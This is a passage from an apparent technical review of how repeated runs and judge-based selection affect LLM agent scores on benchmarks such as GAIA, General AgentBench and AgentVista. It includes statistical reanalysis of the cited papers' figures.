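These intervals are too wide, because both methods answered the same questions. For such comparisons, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend McNemar's test in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. The test counts only the questions that one method solved and the other missed. Zhu and colleagues do not report those counts, but the net gains give a best case if we assume that selection solved every question the single run solved. Level 1 would then have six gains and no losses, for a p-value of 0.03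 (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two methods were equally good). Level 2 would have five gains and no losses, for a p-value of 0.06. At Level 3, step-level selection would have three gains and no losses, for a p-value of 0.25, so even the best case is weak evidence that it helps on hard questions.

The difference in gains between levels is even harder to establish. In the same best case, run-level selection corrected the answers to 6 of 53 questions at Level 1 and 1 of 26 at Level 3. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such proportions, gives a p-value of 0.42. If the true gains are 11 and 4 points, detecting the difference reliably would take close to 200 questions per level, and more if selection sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

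The evidence for the overall gain of 12 questions is stronger. That gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if selection failed fewer than ten questions that the single run had solved.

Other measurements on GAIA show how far Level 3 scores move by chance or with small changes to the agent:

- *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) ran a trained version of the small open model Qwen3-8B eight times on GAIA's text-only validation questions, of which 12 are at Level 3. The same agent solved none of the 12 in its worst run and four in its best.
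- *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, lists GPT-4.1 in two other agent set-ups. It solved nine Level 3 questions in one and six in the other, against seven in Zhu and colleagues' set-up. That spread of three questions is as large as the whole step-level gain.
- Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question. It solved 44% of Level 3, and the confidence interval still ran from 28% to 60%. Extra runs cannot make up for having only 26 questions.

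### Numbers that do not fit together

Zhu and colleagues also report pass@2 and pass@4 for GPT-4.1. At Level 3, pass@2 was 42.31% (11 questions) and pass@4 was 34.62% (nine questions). Pass@4 can't be lower than pass@2 if the four runs include the two, so either the figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong. If they come from different runs, two attempts solved two more questions than four did through luck alone, which is twice the Level 3 gain from run-level selection.

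The middle level has a milder oddity, because a second run added about one solved question to the 50 that a single run had solved, while the third and fourth together added ten. On average, each new run should add no more than the one before it. Chance can produce this pattern, so the gains measured at each number of runs are rough estimates.

Some rows also fit slightly different question counts. The step-level percentages match 52 questions at Level 1 and 87 at Level 2, as if one question had changed level. Depending on which question moved, step-level selection gained one or two questions at Level 1 and one or none at Level 2. The pass@2 and pass@4 figures for GPT-4.1 match 51, 85 and 26 questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3, a total of 162, and the majority-voting score of 56.8% also fits 162 questions but not 165. Three missing questions change the totals little, but the run-level gain at Level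 3 was only one question.

### How much was there to select?

The pass@4 figures, whatever their flaws, separate two reasons for a small gain: a shortage of correct runs and a judge that overlooks them.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 66% | 58% | 27% |
| Pass@4 if every question at a level were equally hard | 99% | 97% | 72% |
| Pass@4 as measured | 82% | 72% | 35% |
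| Headroom (points) | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Gain from the judge (points) | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Captured share | 69% | 43% | 50% |

The second row applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^4 to the single-run score. The measured scores are far lower, especially at Level 3, where the gap is 37 points. GPT-4.1 failed 17 of the 26 Level 3 questions in all four runs, so even with a perfect judge it would have solved only two more than in a single run. The actual judge picked the correct answer for one of those two.

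This supports the view that the run-level gain at Level 3 was small mainly because few questions were solvable. The captured shares do not show that the judge was worse on hard questions. Its 50% at Level 3 is one question out of two, and would be one out of four if the 11 questions from the pass@2 row were solvable. The judge missed the most questions at Level 2, where it returned the right answer on 55 of the 61 questions the four runs had solved.

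Errors in the benchmark account for some of the unsolved questions. In *GAIA-Verified*, the Hugging Face user anivenu audited the 165 validation questions in July 2026 and judged 27 defective. Some relied on web sources that had changed or vanished, others had wording that did not lead to the official answer, and a few had official answers that were wrong from the start. A judge gets no credit for picking a correct answer that differs from the official one. Some of these questions may still have worked in 2025. Level 3 may well have a disproportionate share of the defective questions, because it was the hardest level to write. When Mialon and colleagues had new annotators check the drafts, 75% of the Level 1 questions were valid as written, compared with only 47% of the Level 3 questions.

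Level 3 has the least headroom for some agents but not for others. *Don't Lose the Thread* reports pass@8 by level for Qwen3-8B. For the two OpenAI models that Mustahsan and colleagues tested, pass@4 can be estimated from each model's average score and the correlation between its runs on the same question, if success rates follow a Beta distribution.

| Agent | Level 3 score, one run | Headroom at Level 1 (points) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
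|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, four runs (estimate) | 7% | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, eight runs | 16% | 27 | 35 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1, four runs | 27% | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5 with search, four runs (estimate) | 44% | 10 | 11 | 17 |

The three weaker agents have the least to gain at Level 3. GPT-5 has the most to gain there, because it solves many Level 3 questions some of the time and has fewer mixed results at Level 1. Its runs are also less correlated at Level 3 (0.63) than at Level 1 (0.77). The estimates depend on the assumed distribution and come from few questions, but their direction is expected when an agent improves enough to solve "hard" questions some of the time.

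Agents have kept improving since. On GAIA's leaderboard for its separate test questions, whose answers are private, the top score is 93.36%, from June 2026, with 87.76% at Level 3, about the same as the human annotators. All three levels are easy for an agent that strong, so selection could add only a few points at any of them.

### Mixing different models

Zhu and colleagues also replaced some of the GPT-4.1 runs with runs by Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each of which scored lower than GPT-4.1 on its own.

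| Runs | All levels | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one run | 55.76% | 26.92% |
| Claude 3.7, one run | 50.30% | 42.31% |
| GPT-4.1 twice | 60.49% | 42.31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 | 64.24% | 30.77% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 | 64.24% | 50.00% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.42% | 34.62% |
| GPT-4.1 four times | 69.14% | 34.62% |
| All four models, one run each | 74.55% | 50.00% |

Over all levels, Claude 3.5 scored 13 points below GPT-4.1, but adding a Claude 3.5 run to a GPT-4.1 run raised pass@2 to 64.24%, nearly four points higher than adding a second GPT-4.1 run did. This suggests that the models fail on different questions, which later work on varied attempts examines with larger samples.

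The evidence for mixing models is weaker at Level 3. Four models together solved 13 of the 26 questions, while four runs of GPT-4.1 solved nine. But Claude 3.7 solved 11 in a single run, so most of the advantage could come from including one model that is good at these questions. Adding Claude 3.5 and Gemini to the pair of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 left the Level 3 score at 13. Two of the three mixed pairs also did worse at Level 3 than two runs of GPT-4.1, although that comparison relies on the doubtful pass@2 figure.

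The results from mixing models show that many of the questions GPT-4.1 kept failing were solvable. In its pairing with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 solved about six Level 3 questions that GPT-4.1's run had missed.

The two-run and four-run scores in this table all assume a perfect judge. Zhu and colleagues do not report what their actual judge would have picked from the mixed runs, so the 74.55% is not comparable with the 63.03% that selection achieved in practice. They compare the 74.55% with the scores of the best open-source agents, but that comparison is uncertain too. *Agent KB* (2025) notes that most entries on the GAIA leaderboard at the time reported pass@3, while the papers on other agents may give single-run scores. Mixed scoring rules can also distort a comparison between levels. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) corrects an earlier company report of 77.6% on GAIA, which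 had counted the best of three runs at Level 1 but a single run at Level 2. With one run per question at every level, the score was 75.2%, and the number of Level 1 questions solved fell from 47 to 44.

### The proposed explanations

Zhu and colleagues attribute the run-level gains on easy questions to repeated attempts at using tools. They argue that Levels 1 and 2 depend heavily on calling the right tool correctly, and that four runs give the agent four chances to do so. This is plausible, since a failed web request or a badly written search can spoil an otherwise successful run. But they did not test this explanation, which would require counting failed tool calls at each level or comparing reliable tools with tools that fail at a known rate.

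The paper attributes the step-level gain at Level 3 to wider exploration, since the agent considers four options at each decision, which should matter most where there are many decisions. The gain is only three questions, from seven solved by the single run to ten with step-level best-of-N. Beam search, which also weighs several options at each step, solved nine. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the agent saw more options and the judge intervened at every step after seeing the results of each option. A run in which the agent picked one of its four proposals at random would show how much the judge contributed.

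The third explanation is accumulated error. Zhu and colleagues warn in their introduction that agents' mistakes build up over many steps, so standard best-of-N methods can seriously harm the final result. Their results do not support this, because neither run-level nor step-level selection scored below the single run. They do not report success by number of steps, and GAIA's levels cannot substitute for that measure because a Level 3 question usually needs more steps, more tools and more obscure facts all at once.

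The judge is the only factor Zhu and colleagues varied while keeping the sampling method the same. When selecting among complete runs, majority voting scored 56.8%, a judge that scored each candidate separately reached 59.39%, and a judge that read the whole list reached 63.03%. Judging the whole list also beat separate scoring by four to eight questions in step-level selection, beam search and tree search. None of these four differences is large enough to be certain on its own, but all four favor the list, and the gap between voting and the list is almost as large as the whole gain from run-level selection. Zhu and colleagues report these results only for all levels together, so they show that a better judge gets more out of the same number of samples, but not whether it would help more on easy or hard questions.

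## Question answering without tools: larger gains on harder problems

Several experiments have found that models answering questions without tools gain more from repeated attempts on harder problems, the opposite of the GAIA result. In the best-known of these, *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question 40 times and took a majority vote. Voting raised scores by 34–200% on the competition problems of MATH and by 16–69% on the easier word problems of GSM8K. The "agents" in the title are repeated calls to a model that had no tools.

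Those percentages are relative gains. In percentage points, the easier benchmark gained more with every model:

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote among 40 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, GSM8K | 35% | 59% | 24 | 69% |
| Llama2-70B, GSM8K | 54% | 74% | 20 | 37% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 73% | 85% | 12 | 16% |
| Llama2-13B, MATH | 3% | 9% | 6 | 200% |
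| Llama2-70B, MATH | 5% | 11% | 6 | 120% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MATH | 29% | 39% | 10 | 34% |

Voting removed 37–44% of the failures on GSM8K and 6–14% of those on MATH. The 200% gain is also imprecise because it compares two small, rounded scores, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 140% to 280%. Measured in points, as in the GAIA study, the gains were larger on easier questions, which matches the GAIA result.

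Li and colleagues also concluded that weaker models gain more. This was true on GSM8K, where Llama2-13B gained twice as many points as GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the strongest of the three models gained the most points on MATH and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Weaker models also gained slightly more in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested newer models by voting among five answers to 77 questions from the US law school entrance exam. Two small models, starting at 52% and 56%, each answered three more questions correctly, while six stronger models, all starting above 93%, gained between zero and two. None of these differences is statistically significant.

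### Three kinds of difficulty

GSM8K and MATH differ in many ways at once, so Li and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could vary one kind of difficulty at a time. The model receives S pairs of whole numbers between −I and I, multiplies each pair, adds up the products, and says which of K equally likely ranges contains the total. The team tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with one answer and with a vote among 40 answers.

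| Kind of difficulty | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent difficulty | Size of the numbers (I), from 10 to 400 | The gain grew, was largest at 100 and 200, and shrank at 400 |
| Number of steps | Pairs to multiply (S), from 1 to 8 | The gain grew throughout |
| Prior probability of the right answer | Number of ranges (K), from 4 to 32 | Accuracy was higher when there were fewer ranges |

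Li and colleagues call these gains relative too, but here they define the gain as accuracy with 40 answers minus accuracy with one. The results are therefore in percentage points, and they are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores that harder problems gain more.

Simple arithmetic can explain why the gain rises and then falls as inherent difficulty increases. Suppose there are four ranges, and the model picks the right one 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. A vote among 40 answers is then right about 90% of the time, a gain of 50 points. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the vote is right about half the time. At 25% the model is guessing and voting adds nothing, so a 15-point loss of accuracy eliminates the entire 50-point gain.

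The gain from extra steps ranged from 4 to 18 points with small numbers and two answer ranges, and from 16 to 48 points with larger numbers and four answer ranges. The two settings are not directly comparable, because a random guess between two ranges is right half the time. The gain never shrank as steps increased, but the longest problem had only eight multiplications. On longer problems, the gain would presumably shrink once the model was close to guessing.

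The third result concerns accuracy, so it does not show whether questions with unlikely answers gain more from voting, but it suggests a way to make such questions easier. The model's accuracy on the 32-range task rose from 21% to 31% when it first chose among eight broad ranges and then among the narrower ranges inside its choice.

### Voting at every step

Li and colleagues also had the model split the eight-step problem into parts and vote on each part before moving to the next. This gained 15 to 42 points, more than voting only on the final answer. The gain kept growing up to I = 400, by which point the gain from voting only on the final answer had shrunk.

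Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a single mistake. A separate model call proposed each move, and the system kept sampling until one move led every other by k votes. If the model proposes the right move with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

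p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million. A million-move puzzle would then be solved about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises the success rate to about 99%.

The method works only if someone has already divided the task into very small steps and, at each step, the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. An agent repairing software usually meets neither condition, since it must decide each next step itself.

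### Difficulty measured by the model's own failures

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), from the ACL student workshop, found that gains on harder questions were larger in percentage points as well. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and compared majority voting with methods in which model calls read each other's answers. The most accurate method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer the question, further copies read all the answers and write new ones, and a final call writes the result. With 16 calls per question, it raised the score from 64.3% to 71.4%, while voting reached 68.7% at best.

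Difficulty was based on how often the model answered a question correctly in 20 attempts on its own. Hard questions were those it got right less than 25% of the time, and easy ones those it got right more than 75% of the time.

| Questions | One answer | 15–20 times the computing budget | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% |
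| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

The 9-point gain on hard questions is an average over all the methods that used this budget, not just mixture-of-agents. In the table, easy questions gain little, but the difference between 8.5 and 9.0 points is too small to show that hard questions gain more than medium ones.

Sorting questions this way may also exaggerate the gain on hard ones. Some questions land in the hard group because the model was unlucky in its 20 attempts, and it would do better on them in new attempts even without extra computation. This matters if the one-answer scores come from the same 20 attempts. If difficulty has the same kind of U-shaped spread as in the earlier probability examples, new single answers would score about 11% on the hard group, so the true gain there would be about 6 points. Medium questions would gain the most, at about 8 points, and easy ones would gain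 between 3 and 4.

### Where hard questions stop gaining

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, measured how much a perfect selector can help on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of places. With up to 256 attempts per problem, GPT-4o's score on 100 easier problems rose from 42% to 95%. On 100 problems with more places, the score did not improve significantly.

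Majority voting can stop helping earlier, as the modal ceiling implies. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting among 64 answers raised the average score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But voting made Qwen less likely to answer correctly on 57% of the questions, and Llama on 66%. The averages rose because of large gains, up to 70 points, on a few questions.

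*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard question as one that voting gets wrong when the number of votes is unlimited. With GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions, more votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Under this definition, hard questions cannot gain from a large number of votes on any model or benchmark, so the finding does not contradict Li and colleagues' results on problems that are merely harder than others.

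A benchmark can also become too easy to show much gain. MATH was the hard benchmark in 2024, when GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 29%. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one answer and 99.6% when a second model chose the most consistent of 15 answers.

### What changes when the model acts

Short answers can be chosen by vote, but the result depends heavily on how much the wrong answers agree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 answers, eight of them correct. A vote among nine of these picks the correct answer 20.5% of the time if all the wrong answers are the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

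Agents' actions raise the same difficulty as code. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) reports that sampled actions may not match exactly when many actions are possible. Li and colleagues avoided this problem for short programs by choosing the program whose text was most similar to the others, which gained 4 to 9 points. This method favours typical programs, whether or not they work.

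Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also make headroom look larger than it is. Balachandran and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 48.1% of GPQA questions correctly on average and 74.2% at least once in five attempts. Random guessing among four options would answer 76% correctly at least once in five attempts. An agent has almost no chance of guessing the answer to a free-form GAIA question, so a correct run is better evidence that it can solve the question.

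Short answers also use far fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than agent runs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 326 tokens per answer to a MATH problem, or about 13,000 for 40 answers. In Lee, Erdogan and colleagues' *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a web agent used about 96,000 tokens for one run on a task. Researchers can therefore sample 40 or more answers to each question, while the GAIA study used four runs, and the extra attempts help more on hard problems than on easy ones.

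Differences in starting accuracy explain less. Starting scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro were nearer the middle of the range, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's 29% on MATH was close to GPT-4.1's 27% on the hardest GAIA questions.

For agents too, gains should rise with difficulty and then fall, because this pattern depends only on how often attempts succeed, but the size of the gains from voting may differ. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents with search tools answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Voting among three runs added between 0.1 and 2.0 points for four models, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on answers without tools. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action can send several runs towards the same wrong answer. But the earlier work used older models, and Loo found a gain of only 0.4 points on HotpotQA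 without tools, even with 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The small gains may therefore be due as much to the benchmark and newer models as to the use of tools.

Li and colleagues' finding that problems with more steps gain more is the least likely to carry over to agents. Their model could retry a sum without consequences, but a web agent that clicks the wrong button may be unable to return to where it was. Lee and colleagues had an agent vote on its next action at every step. On WebArena-Lite, where tasks took 8 to 12 steps, ten votes per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, and 20 votes gave no further improvement. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks averaged 17.4 steps, the rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20. They suggest that similar actions with different wording split the vote. When a model instead read five proposals and chose one, the success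 rate on the longer tasks rose to 27.4%, so voting caused at least part of the drop.

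## Hard mixed benchmarks: correct runs appear but are not chosen

When an agent attempts a hard task several times, it often produces a correct run but fails to pick it. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sampled five models up to four times on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Averaged over models and domains, a single run succeeded 31.6% of the time, and at least one of four runs succeeded on 46.2% of tasks. When each model compared its own four runs and chose one, the average success rate was 36.1%, which closed about 31% of the gap between those two rates.

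In *AGENTVISTA*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash choose among 16 of its own runs on a benchmark of questions about photographs. Its score rose from 21.05% to 30.62%. A perfect selector would have reached 51.67%, so the model achieved about 31% of the possible gain.

### One agent and 301 tools

Li and colleagues' benchmark, General AgentBench, combines tasks from seven existing benchmarks.

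| Domain | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 189 | Find obscure facts online (BrowseComp) or carry out everyday tasks on websites (WebVoyager) |
| Coding | 130 | Fix GitHub issues (SWE-bench Verified) or work at a command line (Terminal-Bench) |
| Reasoning | 75 | Calculate an answer from figures scattered through long documents (MathHay) |
| Tool use | 102 | Serve simulated customers under a company's rules (Tau2-Bench) or combine many online services (MCP-Bench) |

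Here the agent sees all 301 tools for every request and has to work out which ones it needs, whereas benchmarks usually provide only the tools that suit their tasks. Most of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored 10–30% lower in relative terms than with the specialised tools. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9% to 47.1%. On WebVoyager, about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool calls went to tools from other domains, compared with about 5% on SWE-bench Verified.

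The sampling experiment used DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2025.

### Two ways to choose, scored differently

In the single-candidate procedure, the model reads one run at a time and labels it "Correct" or "Wrong". The instructions tell it to judge the final answer above all, even if the agent reached it by faulty reasoning, and not to trust the answers too much.

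Li and colleagues then score these labels only on the correct runs. The score therefore measures how often the judge recognises a correct run, but not how often it approves a wrong one. A judge that approved every run would get the highest possible score, equal to pass@N, but its labels would not help choose which run to return. Computing the score also requires the answer key, so it does not measure the accuracy of a deployed agent, which has to return one run without the key.

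The pairwise procedure returns one run. The model compares the first two runs, keeps the one it judges better, compares that one with the third, and so on. Four runs take three comparisons, and the score is the share of tasks on which the returned run is correct.

In this procedure, one wrong comparison eliminates a correct run. Suppose one of four runs is correct and the judge prefers it to a wrong run 80% of the time. If the correct run comes first or second in the order, it has to win three comparisons and survives 51% of the time. If it comes last, it has to win only one. Averaged over the four positions, it survives 62% of the time.

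### Results by domain

The table averages the five models, with up to four runs per task.

| Domain | Single run | Pass@4 | Pairwise choice | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 64% |
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% | about 0% |

The tool-use figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the set of tasks seems to change between columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pairwise score falls from 52.7% with one run to 38.3% with two, but 52.7% is close to the average of its single-run scores on Tau2-Bench and MCP-Bench, while 38.3% is its single-run score on Tau2-Bench alone. For DeepSeek-V3.2, pass@2, pass@3 and pass@4 all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 47, although the domain has 102 tasks. The other three models show no such jump, and they captured about 30% of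 their headroom.

Li and colleagues emphasise that results sometimes got worse as models chose among more runs. Pairwise choice among four runs scored below a single run in five of the 20 combinations of model and domain. Two of the five are the doubtful tool-use figures for Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Another two, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on reasoning, each amount to two fewer correct answers out of 75. This is thin evidence that a model's own choices do harm, but there is strong evidence that they miss many correct runs, since the pairwise score was below pass@4 in every combination.

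Majority voting did better than pairwise choice on average in all four domains. For search and reasoning, a model grouped equivalent answers and returned the largest group's answer, which a deployed agent could also do. Voting reached 25.1% on search and 50.1% on reasoning, or 57% and 58% of the headroom. On reasoning, the correct answer was often the most common one, but the model rejected it when comparing two transcripts at a time. A deployed agent could not reproduce the voting results for coding and tool use, because Li and colleagues calculated them from the runs' official grades. In coding, they counted how many runs passed the hidden tests and took the majority outcome.

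### Whether the gap follows difficulty or checkability

The gap between pass@4 and the pairwise score was smallest in coding, at 4.8 points, and largest in reasoning, at 16 points. Coding also had the lowest single-run success rate but the highest captured share, which does not fit the idea that selectors fail because tasks are hard. The imperfect-selector formula predicts the opposite for a judge of constant quality, which suggests the models were better at telling good runs from bad ones in coding.

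Coding runs give a judge more to check than MathHay answers do. The transcript contains error messages, command output and often the results of tests the agent wrote, so the judge can tell a run that ended in an unexplained error from one that ended cleanly. A MathHay answer is a number the agent calculated from facts found in long documents. To check it, the judge has to find those facts again and redo the calculation, which is about as much work as answering the question.

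Checkability explains the order of the domains reasonably well, but four domains that differ in many ways can't establish that it is the cause. Within coding alone, the captured share ranged from 41% for Qwen3-235B to 82% for DeepSeek-R1. Voting captured about the same share in reasoning as in search, so some of the difference between domains comes from the pairwise procedure. A cleaner experiment would keep the tasks and runs fixed and vary only the evidence in the transcript, for example by removing test output from coding runs.

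### GPT-5 as an outside judge

Using a stronger judge generally lowered scores. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the same runs with the single-candidate procedure, and with four runs it scored lower than the models did when they judged themselves in 13 of the 15 combinations outside tool use. The difference was largest in search, where GPT-5 averaged 12.0% and the models' own judgments averaged 21.3%.

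The paper's proposed explanation, which it does not test, is "solution familiarity": a model may find its own way of working easier to evaluate than another model's. The scoring allows a simpler explanation. The single-candidate score rewards approving correct runs and never penalises approving wrong ones, so a lenient judge scores higher than a strict one even if the strict one separates right from wrong better. If models approve most of their own work, they will do well on this measure, and GPT-5 may simply have been a stricter judge. Deciding between the two explanations would also require each judge's approval rate on wrong runs.

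The comparison at one run per task is even weaker, because the models' own score there equals pass@1 exactly, as if they had approved every run. GPT-5's score, by contrast, is already lowered by the correct runs it rejected. Its strictness varied by domain. It approved about 86% of the correct single runs in coding and 84% in reasoning, but only about a third in search. A BrowseComp answer can be right even when the transcript contains little direct support for it, and a judge told to be sceptical may reject it for that reason.

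Li and colleagues also raised the number of runs to 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coding and tool-use tasks. Pass@N kept rising, and every selector stayed below it. Voting gained less and less from the extra runs. Pairwise choice scored lower than voting but improved faster as the pool grew, so its captured share may not stay as low in larger pools as it was at four runs.

In a stability check that repeated the judges' verdicts three times for Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding, the scores varied by about half a point. But the repeated scores match those for one run per task, where a pairwise judge has nothing to compare, so the check reveals little about how reliably the model chooses among four runs.

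### Sixteen attempts at questions about photographs

AgentVista has 209 questions that start from real photographs or screenshots. One asks which German beer in a photo has the most alcohol per can, and another asks which university's basketball arena the photo shows. The agent can search the web, search for images, open pages and run code to crop or enlarge a picture. Each question has one short reference answer, and GPT-4.1 compares the agent's answer with it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 14 models in the main experiment, answered 27.3% correctly.

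In the sampling experiment, Gemini 3 Flash made up to 16 independent runs per question and then scored them itself. The highest-scoring run counted as its answer.

| Runs | Chosen run correct | Pass@N | Headroom (points) | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.05% | 21.05% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 24.88% | 26.07% | 5.0 | 76% |
| 4 | 26.32% | 34.22% | 13.2 | 40% |
| 8 | 28.23% | 42.59% | 21.5 | 33% |
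| 16 | 30.62% | 51.67% | 30.6 | 31% |

The score rose with every doubling of the number of runs. With 16 runs, it passed the single-run score of Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model. The share the judge captured fell because each doubling after the first added eight or nine points to pass@N but only about two to the score.

These shares are slightly too low because the first run did better than average. A run picked at random from the 16 was correct only 18.05% of the time, and using that figure as the starting point gives a captured share of 37% at 16 runs.

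A single run of Gemini 3 Flash answered 44 of the 209 AgentVista questions correctly, and the chosen run answered 64. At least one of the 16 runs was correct on 108 questions. The model therefore never produced a correct answer on 101 questions, and on another 44 it produced a correct run but chose an incorrect one. If every question had been equally hard, at least one of the 16 runs would have been correct on about 98% of them, so the questions vary widely in difficulty, like the mathematics problems in Iyengar's analysis.

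Su and colleagues' study of errors suggests why the judge missed so many correct runs. They had Gemini 3 Flash label the failed runs of four models, and the most common cause of failure was misreading the image. In the arena question, Gemini 3 Pro misread a blurred logo on the floor, settled on the wrong university and then found support for it in the shape of the roof trusses. Every later step in such a run follows sensibly from the first mistake, so a judge that also cannot read the logo has little reason to reject the run. In the sampling experiment, the judge and the agent were the same model. Su and colleagues did not try another judge, so this explanation is untested.

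Choosing a correct run is still difficult with newer models and more runs. In *Blind Spots* (2026), several models chose among 32 runs by the small model Qwen3.5-9B on each terminal task. A random choice succeeded on 42.0% of tasks in TerminalBench-Lite and 21.6% in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while picking a correct run whenever one existed would have succeeded on 85.0% and 56.2%. Small judge models recovered less of this difference than the larger GLM-5.2 did. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) similarly found, using recorded runs on 14 tasks, that extra runs helped only if the judge could distinguish real successes from plausible failures.

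Training can improve the judge, at least in coding. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by Rahman and colleagues chose better than the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Longer runs instead of more runs

An agent can also spend extra computation on a single run, which avoids having to choose among runs. Li and colleagues tested this by setting a budget for the agent's context, the text it has accumulated, including tool results. If the agent tried to finish early, they told it to keep working, and when it reached the budget, they told it to answer. They started a new run for each budget.

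| Context budget (tokens) | Qwen3-235B, search | Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | Qwen3-235B, coding | Gemini 2.5 Flash, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 5.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| 80,000 | 12.6% | 16.6% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| 96,000 | 14.6% | 17.6% | 27.7% | 22.3% |
| 112,000 | 20.1% | 17.6% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| 128,000 | 18.1% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 20.0% |

Scores generally rose at first and then stalled or fell. The project's web page, *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, calls the turning point a "context ceiling" and reports that in search it comes at about 112,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B and 96,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper now uses the term "scaling plateau", defined as the budget beyond which no increase brings a statistically significant gain.

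The exact token budgets at which scores peak are uncertain, because Qwen3-235B's drop in search after 112,000 tokens is only about four tasks, and so is Gemini's entire rise from 64,000 to 96,000. Qwen3-235B's coding score fell more, from 27.7% to 18.4%. Some scores fell from the start. DeepSeek-R1 did best on search with the smallest budget, scoring 20.6%, and scored 5.5% at 96,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues suggest two causes. A long history may interfere with the agent's reasoning and lead it to abandon a correct answer. Chance also plays a part, because each budget was a separate run, and individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, since that would require following one run and recording its current answer at each length.

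Li and colleagues tried to make better use of the extra steps by having the agent summarise its progress before each one, and by having GPT-5 criticise its work so that it could revise. This raised the scores but did not remove the plateau. With GPT-5's feedback, Qwen3-235B's coding score at 80,000 tokens was 25.6%, compared with 23.1% without it. The score with feedback also declined at the largest budgets.

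For Qwen3-235B, several runs did better than one long run, even with imperfect selection. A single run scored at most 20.1% on search and 27.7% on coding across five length budgets, while choosing among four ordinary runs by pairwise comparison scored 22.6% and 29.7%. This comparison favours the long run, because its best budget was picked after the results were known. With a perfect selector, the four runs would have scored 26.6% and 40.0%.

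## Coding tasks: choosing among finished runs

Coding runs give a selector more to check, but it can still miss most of the available gain. Kwok and colleagues' selector captured 38% of the headroom on Terminal-Bench but only 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where it chose among runs by three models. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, which runs its own checks on the finished work, did better on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, though its choice could affect the result on only 36 of the 89 tasks there.

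### The two benchmarks

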